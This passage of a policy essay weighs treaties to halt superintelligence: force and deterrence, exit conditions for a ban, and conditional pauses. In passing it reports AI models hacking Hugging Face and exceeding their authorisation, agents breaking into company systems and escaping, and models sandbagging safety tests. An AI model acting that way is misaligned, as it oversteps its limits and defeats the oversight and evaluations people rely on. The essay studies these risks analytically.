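Members would already be refusing to sell AI chips to outsiders, and under the earlier treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, only members may own or run chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. If an outsider went ahead, members would normally try economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force, though they could skip these steps in an emergency. The draft justifies acting early on the grounds that AI threats develop quickly, so governments might treat almost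 any serious case as an emergency.

A country could withdraw from the agreement with twelve months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, members could still attack the project.

The draft also bars an attacker from annexing territory or overthrowing a government, and requires it to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Members promise not to retaliate against measured actions, but a country outside the agreement, which may be the most likely target, has made no such promise.

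Nobody has to approve an attack beforehand. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterward, but the United States or China could block a finding against its own strike, just as either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

The drafters acknowledge that similar treaties usually leave the threat of force unstated. They made it explicit because they think countries are more likely to comply if they know the consequences of breaking the treaty, and because a written rule can limit abuse.

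### What the UN Charter allows

The United Nations Charter forbids countries to use or threaten force against one another. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

The draft agreement relies on Article 51 and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Many lawyers accept that a country may act when an attack is imminent, but building a data centre is not an attack. A project that might kill everyone by accident is even harder to fit into the rule, since its builders do not intend to attack anyone.

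Members of the agreement could not make a strike on a non-member lawful just by agreeing among themselves that it was. A treaty does not bind countries that never joined it, and the UN Charter overrides other treaties where they conflict. A commenter on a forum copy of Yudkowsky's essay knew of no treaty that lets its members use force against an outsider unless the outsider attacks first. Yudkowsky agreed that such an alliance would be extraordinary.

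A Security Council vote is the clearest lawful route to using force. The United States and China would presumably vote in favor if they led the coalition, but Britain, France and Russia could each veto it. In ordinary cases, the draft asks members to appeal to the council before using force, but it allows them to act without the council's approval.

### What happened after Osirak

Yudkowsky's precedent is the June 1981 raid in which Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. He argues that without the raid, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The forum commenter replied that the raid was unlawful, though he thought Israel had made the right decision. The UN Security Council had unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

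Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a scholar of the Iraqi nuclear programme, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one because of it. Losing the reactor forced Iraq's scientists to take a slower, more difficult route, but a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Her findings show that a successful strike can make a government want the weapon more and lead it to hide the work. They don't rule out Yudkowsky's claim, because nobody knows what Iraq would have done with a working reactor.

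A coalition would have one advantage over Israel, because it could control the supply of advanced chips and so make it hard for a country to replace a data centre it had lost. But a missile can't destroy what researchers have learned, or copies of a model stored elsewhere. After a strike, a government might hide its remaining chips in small sites.

MIRI's researchers also cite attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Stuxnet, a computer program reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and American aircraft joined nine days later. Both countries still thought an attack necessary fifteen years after Stuxnet, which suggests that the sabotage had delayed the programme without ending it. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if a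 coalition attacked a country that did.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang think rival countries can restrain one another without a treaty. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

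*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country racing to build superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, because it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a country that expected this would have little reason to begin. Solving the alignment problem would not protect the project, because rivals would still fear being dominated.

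The threatened measures become steadily more severe:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what to target.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly corrupt data, damage the model or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre, its cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre or the power plants that supply it.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

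Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, but they also doubt that anyone could protect a large project from one. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and saboteurs could still attack it during construction.

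*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium. It argues that armies want many of the dangerous abilities that would trigger a pause, that each side would suspect the other of working in secret, and that countries will break treaties that aren't backed by the threat of force. MIRI's plan meets much of this objection because it includes both inspections and force. The main difference is that MIRI wants the United States and China to act together against anyone who breaks a common rule, whereas under the paper's own proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), they threaten each other, and each decides for itself when the other has gone too far.

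Nobody knows where that point is. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that countries' red lines on AI are unclear, and asks how seriously a country would take an attack on its AI infrastructure. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI progress is gradual and partly invisible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A company could be automating its research inside an ordinary commercial data centre, and a rival government might notice too late or attack by mistake.

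Hidden facilities cause a related problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it, and that countries could improve both abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. Their argument about hypersonic missiles and underground construction applies to enormous projects, and would weaken if better methods let developers work at smaller sites.

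The least violent kinds of sabotage are also poor ways to show resolve. Hendrycks and colleagues favor secret cyberattacks partly because training runs often fail anyway, which makes sabotage hard to detect. But a government that blames its own engineers for a failed run learns nothing about its rival's resolve. Mistaking an accident for a foreign attack is more dangerous. In summer 2026 AI agents broke into companies' systems without orders from any government, and officials could easily blame a similar accident on a rival. The incident channel that the United States and China have since agreed to set up might help them avoid that mistake.

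Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. A country that wanted to keep its threat credible might then fire on a data centre and risk a nuclear response. Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to build data centres far from cities and to explain their escalation steps in advance. Remote sites would reduce deaths from the first strike but do little to stop the conflict from spreading.

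*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why nuclear deterrence may not carry over to AI. Suppose a country is considering a nuclear first strike that would disarm its enemy with probability π. Success is worth *V*, failure brings a retaliatory attack that costs *D*, and the attempt costs *I* either way. Attacking pays only if

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* > 0

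so the prize has to be worth more than

*V*\* = [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π

If π is 50%, *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, an attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 1,020. Doubling *D*, the damage from retaliation, raises that threshold to 2,020, so more destructive weapons make an attack less attractive. In the model's AI race, *D* gives neither side a reason to wait, because a country that holds back is no safer when its rival may build the dangerous system anyway.

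Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to deter countries from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects. But a government that loses a data centre can try again, so the threat of sabotage alone is a much weaker deterrent than the threat of nuclear retaliation.

### When the risk of war would be worth taking

Yudkowsky's argument holds only if the project is more dangerous than the war and the strike has a good chance of stopping the disaster. Suppose the project has a chance *p* of killing everyone if nobody stops it, a strike has a chance *s* of preventing this if it was going to happen, and a nuclear war would kill half of humanity. If the aim is to minimise expected deaths among people now alive, the highest acceptable chance that the strike starts such a war is 2*ps*.

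| Chance the project would kill everyone | Acceptable risk of nuclear war if a strike works half the time | If it works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.2% |

Counting future generations would justify more risk, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But a strike that only delays the project may have a low *s*, as Osirak suggests. The table also assumes that the war would not happen otherwise.

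The relevant *p* is the danger from the particular site. Someone could believe that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and still think that one illegal data centre was very unlikely to produce it. MIRI's draft treats any breach of its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which blurs this difference. A training run just over the draft's cap would probably produce a model weaker than many already in use. Bombing a nuclear-armed country over that run would be reckless even on most of Yudkowsky's assumptions. The draft does require force to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out such a strike, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether a strike meets that requirement.

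War is also possible without a halt. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that if the United States seemed about to gain powerful AI alone, its adversaries might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would also encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. Even mistaken fears of a disarming strike could make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis. An agreement that included both the United States and China would reduce these dangers, but a coalition that left out one of them might increase the risk.

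A credible threat may never have to be carried out. Yudkowsky wants governments to state it plainly because wars have often started when one country failed to predict another's response. His example is Hitler, who may have mistaken Britain's polite warnings about Poland for conciliation. A reader corrected him, saying that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who was convinced the British were bluffing. If so, plainer warnings might not have helped.

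A coalition's threat of force would be credible only if the coalition seemed to fear the data centre more than retaliation. That would be easiest against a country without nuclear weapons, much harder against North Korea, and hardest between the United States and China, the relationship that matters most for MAIM. A president who calls the danger a hoax could not make the threat credible. If new evidence convinced American and Chinese leaders that superintelligence could kill everyone, it would probably convince most other governments too, and few of them would want to test the threat. MIRI's researchers want force available mainly for use against any governments that still expect to benefit from a superintelligence.

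## What would have to be shown before a ban ended

Few governments would enforce a halt, let alone risk a war for one, without knowing how the halt could end. Finke thinks this question has had little attention because the people drafting proposals naturally began with the restrictions. He imagines a cap on training compute that governments raise in steps, with a "relaxation condition" that must be met before each step. Raising the cap far enough would amount to ending the agreement, so he treats termination conditions as one kind of relaxation condition.

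He assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed, that some weaker countries have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. A country that cheated would lose little except its reputation. The conditions for ending the ban therefore have to look achievable enough that governments would rather wait than break the agreement.

### Four criteria for an exit

Finke grades possible conditions by four criteria, which he puts in this order of importance:

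1. Accuracy: the condition becomes true when AI development is safe enough to continue, and not before.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: a country can still leave if its view of the risks and benefits changes.
3. Verifiability: every signatory can tell whether the condition holds.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Conditions for ending a ban that more accurately reflect the danger are usually harder to verify. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether the danger has changed. "Alignment is solved" is a much better measure of the danger, but experts could argue for years about whether it was true.

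The order assumes that the governments that sign fear AI roughly as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war, and that they expect AI to make their economies grow much faster. Fear makes them more willing to accept intrusive inspections and unfamiliar rules, and the prospect of growth makes them want the limits lifted as soon as that is safe. A government that doubted the danger would probably rank its own freedom to leave first.

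### How earlier treaties end

Finke looked for models in arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. None includes criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its aim. Their exit clauses mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

Some treaties have a fixed term, though their members can later make them permanent. START, the 1991 agreement to cut American and Soviet nuclear weapons, was to run for 15 years, with the option of a five-year extension. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty began with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

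Other treaties have no end date but let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal. No country has used the exit clause in the Biological Weapons Convention, although Boris Yeltsin, as Russian president, admitted that his country had violated the convention.

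These treaties are an awkward guide for AI because most of them deal with weapons that nobody expects to become safe. A halt that ends when research succeeds has no close precedent. The nearest is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised to research the problem two years before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits.

### The candidate conditions

Finke grades seven types of condition. His text and his summary give different grades to the precedent for having no condition, so the table includes both.

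| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Low or medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
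| Deciding the condition later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A treaty that set no condition for ending the ban and had no exit clause could still end. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all the parties can agree to end a treaty at any time, though one country usually can't leave alone. A narrow exception covers a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Finke gives one likely example, an outsider getting a realistic chance to overtake the signatories. But people drafting AI treaties already worry about this, so a country that relied on the exception would struggle to call the change unforeseen.

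A fixed time limit is simple and familiar, and it could allow time to write a better rule. But developers could prepare for the expiry date, and lobbyists would know when to press governments not to renew the ban.

Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal after extraordinary events. He pictures a country outside the agreement that has been far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit, and starts building a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free of the limits before that country finishes building. The fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, so he doesn't want them to wait longer. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a 2010 study.

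His reasoning depends on how high the cap is. He assumes a cap about as large as one American data centre's contribution to a current frontier run. At the MIRI draft's much lower cap, a thousand H100 chips could reach it in twelve days, and an outsider might already have a building for them. The same argument would then support a notice period of weeks. MIRI's researchers had the opposite worry and chose twelve months to allow time to remove a departing country's chips before it can use them.

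One possible condition for ending a halt is that no AI-related incidents occur. People would still be using existing AI during the halt, so governments could count the accidents and crimes. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A low count would be weak evidence for ending the halt, because it would show only that AI was safe while the halt was in force. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

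If governments replaced competing companies with a single global project, its managers could spend more time on safety without worrying that a rival would overtake them, but they would still need to decide when to go ahead. If the limits could be lifted only after certain countries had joined, any one of those countries could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.

One of Finke's conditions is progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's readiness for AI, including defences against cyberattacks and plans for mass unemployment. It is the only condition he grades high for accuracy, and much of his paper is about how to measure it.

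Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. That is close to what governments want to know, but one that was more cautious than the council, or cared more about unemployment, would not want to be bound by the answer. Governments could instead give the council a list of technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, and relax the limits when researchers had solved them.

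One possible condition for ending a ban is that researchers learn to build AI with provable guarantees. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed extracting the algorithm a neural network has learned and attaching a mathematical proof, which a computer could check, that the algorithm meets a safety requirement. Finke doesn't recommend this or any other specific test, but he says a condition based on it might require such proofs for a kind of AI that could deliver a good share of the economic benefits. Proofs about a toy system would be of little use. Many developers treat the approach as unworkable. Even a valid proof would protect people only against the harms researchers had managed to specify.

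A less ambitious test would pay people to make a model produce harmful output. Finke describes a 2025 experiment, *Constitutional Classifiers*, in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying this and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A regulator who relaxed the limits after the first result would have acted too early.

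Another option is to keep a ban until interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a network, can list every concept a capable model uses and show that the list explains its outputs. Nobody has yet turned this condition into a precise test.

### What Finke recommends

Preparedness is the most accurate condition, but nobody can yet say precisely what it requires. Finke therefore wants governments to impose the limits first and agree on the exit later, a variation on what the ozone negotiators did. His full recommendation is:

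- The agreement lasts five years.
- During that time, the signatories set up an organisation that proposes the relaxation conditions and will judge whether developers have met them.
- The conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society.
- The signatories have to accept the conditions. If they can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
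- A country can withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice.

Finke requires the governments' consent because he expects some to fear AI much more than others and doesn't want the organisation to impose conditions that are too strict or too lax. If unanimity looked impossible, a chosen group of signatories could decide for everyone. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

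This is a sensible way to handle a question nobody can answer yet, but it gives an advantage to whoever wants to resume. Under Finke's agreement, a country that disliked the limits could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension, and be free of the limits after five years. The MIRI draft favors whoever wants to continue the halt, because it has no end date and the United States and China would both have to approve any amendment. Under either agreement, a deadlock would determine whether the limits continued, regardless of how the risk had changed.

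### The conditions campaigners have proposed

The Future of Life Institute's Statement makes "broad scientific consensus" its first condition. That condition could be quite accurate, since scientists would have to consider every kind of evidence, not just a single test. But it is hard to verify because the Statement does not specify who would declare that a consensus exists.

The second condition, "strong public buy-in", is easier to check if governments hold a vote, though voters could approve an unsafe system or reject a safe one. That isn't necessarily a flaw, because the Statement asks for both conditions, and a vote answers the complaint that companies are gambling with people's lives without permission. But if a treaty required every country to approve, any one country could keep the ban in force for everyone.

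PauseAI demands that developers guarantee safety, and only a mathematical proof could come close to meeting that demand. Its proposed agency would approve large training runs one at a time, so a developer that proved one model safe would have to do the same for the next. Democratic control would continue after approval. In Finke's terms, PauseAI's proposal has a relaxation condition but no termination condition.

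The MIRI researchers' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests four conditions for lifting its limits:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they take on.
- Experts have an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
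- A global project, monitored internationally, develops AI with due caution.

The researchers write in their discussion that world leaders might add conditions on unemployment, the concentration of power and other problems, but they leave the details open. The draft agreement's articles on revision and duration include none of these conditions. They provide for a review conference every three years, which all members may attend, but only the Executive Council can change the agreement.

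A track record is the most useful item on the list, because outsiders can check it and it takes years to fake. But it fits poorly with MIRI's main argument, which is that success with weak systems reveals little about the first one strong enough to defeat humanity. During the halt, researchers could build their record only on existing models and small new ones, so anyone who accepts MIRI's argument should doubt that the record would justify lifting the ban. The drafters could reply that they also require a consensus on methods for superintelligence itself, but experts would have to base that consensus on much the same evidence.

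### Who would judge, and how many would have to agree

None of these proposals specifies what share of experts makes a consensus, and the choice matters a good deal. Suppose a council has 20 experts who vote independently. If superintelligence has become safe enough to build, each has a 90% chance of recognising this. If it has not, each has a 30% chance of wrongly believing that it has.

| Votes needed to lift the ban | Chance of lifting it when that is safe | Chance of lifting it when that is dangerous |
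|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | Over 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% | About 1 in 27 million |
| All 20 | 12% | About 1 in 29 billion |

Requiring unanimity would usually keep the ban in place long after the danger had passed. The last column greatly understates the risk of lifting the ban wrongly, because real experts read the same papers and rely on the same tests. If there were a 5% chance that one misleading result would fool all of them, that risk would be at least 5% under every voting rule. Governments would probably gain more from having separate teams test the systems in different ways than from raising the required majority.

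The question put to the experts matters as much as the number of votes required. In a 2023 survey that MIRI's researchers cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% gave a lower figure, so a simple majority vote on whether the risk was below 10% would have passed. Few campaigners would call that a consensus on safety, and MIRI's researchers consider even a 10% risk unacceptable.

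A council could also explain its reasons in a form that outsiders can challenge. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the claim that "AGI will be safe enough" as a structured argument and treats Yudkowsky and Soares's case as a possible rebuttal. One step of that rebuttal is that current techniques can reach superintelligence. The council would have to show which step had failed, and critics could then check that step without trusting the council's overall impression.

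### How each side could game the test

Finke expects companies to work hard to meet a condition, whatever its purpose. They could train a model to pass a known test without making it safer in general, or fund the experts who will vote. Supporters of a ban could work just as hard to prevent a finding of safety. They might insist on a stricter standard each time researchers met the last one, or fill the judging body with people who believe control is impossible, as Stop AI proposes for its federal agency.

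OpenAI's latest tests show that a good result can be hard to interpret. After its models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company wrote a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier model running without its usual safeguards did so 48% of the time and the new model never did. A critical post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, replies that outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, caught the new model misbehaving in other simulated settings. Both findings can be true, because a model may have learned to avoid one kind of overstepping without losing the tendency behind it. A regulator would therefore need tests that the developer had neither written nor seen.

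Models can also cheat on tests without help from their makers. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) warn in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that a model may sandbag, or deliberately hide what it can do, when it detects a test. They analysed 192 models' results on eight safety benchmarks, using statistics that psychologists developed for human exams. The benchmarks overlapped heavily, and three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Good scores on all eight may therefore provide much less evidence than good scores on eight independent tests. The paper's method can catch simple sandbagging, but it may not catch a system much cleverer than its examiners.

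### What anyone can measure in 2026

Researchers can now measure some safety progress well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The agents' best training methods worked on a test the agents had not practised on and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

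All ten faults already had public benchmarks, so the agents could see whether a change had helped. The decision to end a ban would depend on questions that have no such benchmarks. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Scientists would have to agree on almost exactly that to meet the Statement's first condition.

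Without scores, governments would have to rely on expert judgement, and an experiment from August suggests that such judgement is unreliable. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals written by an AI. When the researchers rated proposals alone, their preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% when they discussed the proposals in pairs and felt strongly confident. It reached 77% on the final benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, in each of which one proposal had scored at least two points out of five higher than the other.

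The researchers had between six months and four years of experience and spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. A treaty council could take months, and it would be judging finished research, which is probably easier than guessing which idea will work. Even so, the gain from a short discussion suggests that governments should have their experts debate before voting and not treat a quick survey as a consensus.

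AI judges did worse than the researchers. The best model in the experiment, Fable 5, picked the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. AI has done better at judging other kinds of research. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts rated 72 research ideas from a range of fields, and GPT-6 Astra agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.57). Both the experts and the AI judges agreed least on soundness, the quality a safety council would care about most.

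*SoundnessBench* (2026) found that AI judges of machine-learning proposals are persistently too optimistic. One older open model, Llama 3.3, recognised only 5% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. A harsher prompt raised that to 56%, but the model then missed about a quarter of the sound ones. A council that used such a judge to screen safety research could miss the most important mistakes.

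AI could speed up the research that would end a ban, and companies are counting on this. MIRI's researchers think it might work, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. They expect early AGIs to be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones to be dangerous themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that an automated researcher is most dangerous on tasks that people supervise badly, because its errors can go unnoticed. Progress during a halt would therefore probably come fastest on problems where results can be clearly scored, and a council could receive many good results long before it had an answer about superintelligence.

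## Licensing, triggered pauses and mutual pledges: which partial steps are acceptable?

Partial steps are measures short of a halt, such as licences for developers, pledges by companies to stop if their rivals stop, limits on how fast AI improves, and pauses triggered by signs of danger. Governments need much the same evidence to trigger a pause as to decide whether to end a ban. Politicians who refuse a ban may accept a partial step, and some campaigners would welcome that as a start. But three philosophers have argued that measures that prevent accidents could make extinction more likely.

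### A pause that waits for a trigger

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would let development continue until humans came too close to losing control of AI. They would then halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to test advanced models, would decide when that point had come.

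A 2025 paper from the Existential Risk Observatory proposed a treaty that would place any project above a compute threshold under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the project's models, its information security and how its developer was run, and an international network of safety institutes could pause the work if the risks were unacceptable. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military projects.

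Under the 2024 proposal, a company could still develop more general AI if it showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002%, a limit borrowed from nuclear reactors. A system at that limit would have about a 2% chance of escaping control over a thousand years, and a hundred independent systems in use would together reach the same risk in ten years. The limit is also lenient if losing control could kill everyone, since a reactor accident would not. Reactor engineers can estimate their risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for a neural network.

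PauseAI wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they train it, whereas the conditional treaty would let most development continue until the institutes found a danger. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near could therefore sign the treaty without giving up much, because they would expect the pause never to begin. Yudkowsky and Soares object to the treaty because they think a dangerous system might pass every test until it was strong enough to overpower humanity.

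The trigger is also vague. In 2024 the Observatory considered all existing AI far below the level at which people might lose control. The treaty's wording does not make clear whether the escapes of summer 2026 would have triggered a pause, and institutes under political pressure could easily decide against one.

### Pausing if everyone else does

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to as well. The San Francisco Standard (2025) described Reichstadter's demand in similar terms.

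The demand became the basis of a series of protests in San Francisco. Stop The AI Race (2026), a campaign that Trazzi helps to organise, calls on the head of every AI company to commit publicly to pausing if every other laboratory does. Nearly 200 people, including members of PauseAI, marched for this in March, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Stop AI also took part in one of the protests. By July the organisers had added China to the condition, and Trazzi listed Nate Soares of MIRI among the returning speakers.

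This is a much wider range of people than any one proposal for a ban has attracted. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march because its demand was so precise, and would have stayed away from a general protest against AI (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). A company that makes the pledge doesn't have to do anything until its rivals agree.

Whether a conditional pledge leads to a pause can depend on its exact wording. Suppose four companies each promise to pause if the other three pause. All four could keep training models forever without breaking their promises, because none of them has to stop first. If each promises to pause once the other three have signed, the pause starts when the last company signs. Trazzi's 2025 demand was closer to the second version, but the 2026 demand could mean either. A common start date would remove the ambiguity.

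A single company can also prevent the pause by refusing to sign. If each company independently had an 80% chance of signing, a group of four would all sign 41% of the time, and a group of eight 17% of the time. The real chances would not be independent, because the last holdout would come under heavy pressure to sign. That pressure would be weak on a company in another country.

The companies' answers have moved closer to the demand but do not quite meet it. According to Stop The AI Race, Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause, and Dario Amodei said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. Trazzi replied to such answers that saying what one expects to do is not a commitment. In the summer, employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter asking for the ability to slow development. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's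 *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that the world might need to do so at some point.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when other laboratory heads endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks said that if they didn't, people would know they only wanted rules that suited them. Amodei had already written that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Stop The AI Race then asked San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to enforce a pause within the city, which would not have covered laboratories elsewhere.

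In December Amodei said he would support a pause if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). That is very close to the July marchers' demand. A month earlier he had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements are easiest to reconcile if he thinks China is unlikely to agree, in which case he risks little by offering his support. His support could still help a government negotiating with China, because it would be awkward for Anthropic to oppose an agreement that met his condition.

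A mutual pause would also need some way to deter cheating. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests an unusual deterrent, in which governments and companies publicly declare that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained, and that future AI systems should help to enforce this. If a developer broke the agreement and built a superintelligence with decent values, it might then refuse to reward them. The declaration would be easy to make, but it would not deter a developer who was confident they could make the system obey.

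### What became of the companies' own promises

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. In its revised policy, the company argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

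OpenAI had already included a similar exception in its 2025 safety framework, which allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This exception weakens the promise most when a race is most dangerous, because rivals are then most likely to skip safeguards.

Anthropic's reason is serious, and the marchers accept much of it. They ask for a mutual pause because they don't expect any company to stop alone. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made its promise, and it withdrew the promise as its models became more dangerous. Campaigners can reasonably conclude that a company will keep a voluntary pledge only until doing so hurts its business.

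Anthropic has not ruled out stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would then have to conclude that its whole project was a mistake, which is a much harder condition to meet than the one in the 2023 policy. That policy would have required a pause whenever safeguards fell behind, even if only for a few months.

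He defends the company's approach as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice, good candidates join because of it, and rivals copy the practice to compete for staff. This could plausibly spread better testing, but it is unlikely to spread a pause, because pausing would hurt a rival far more than losing a few recruits.

The White House has also preferred voluntary measures. In late September 2026, six companies and Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

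### Slower progress and limits on self-improvement

Amodei proposes "pacing" instead of a pause. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and hack computers, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

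He changed his mind because recursive self-improvement had begun and OpenAI's agents had escaped. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

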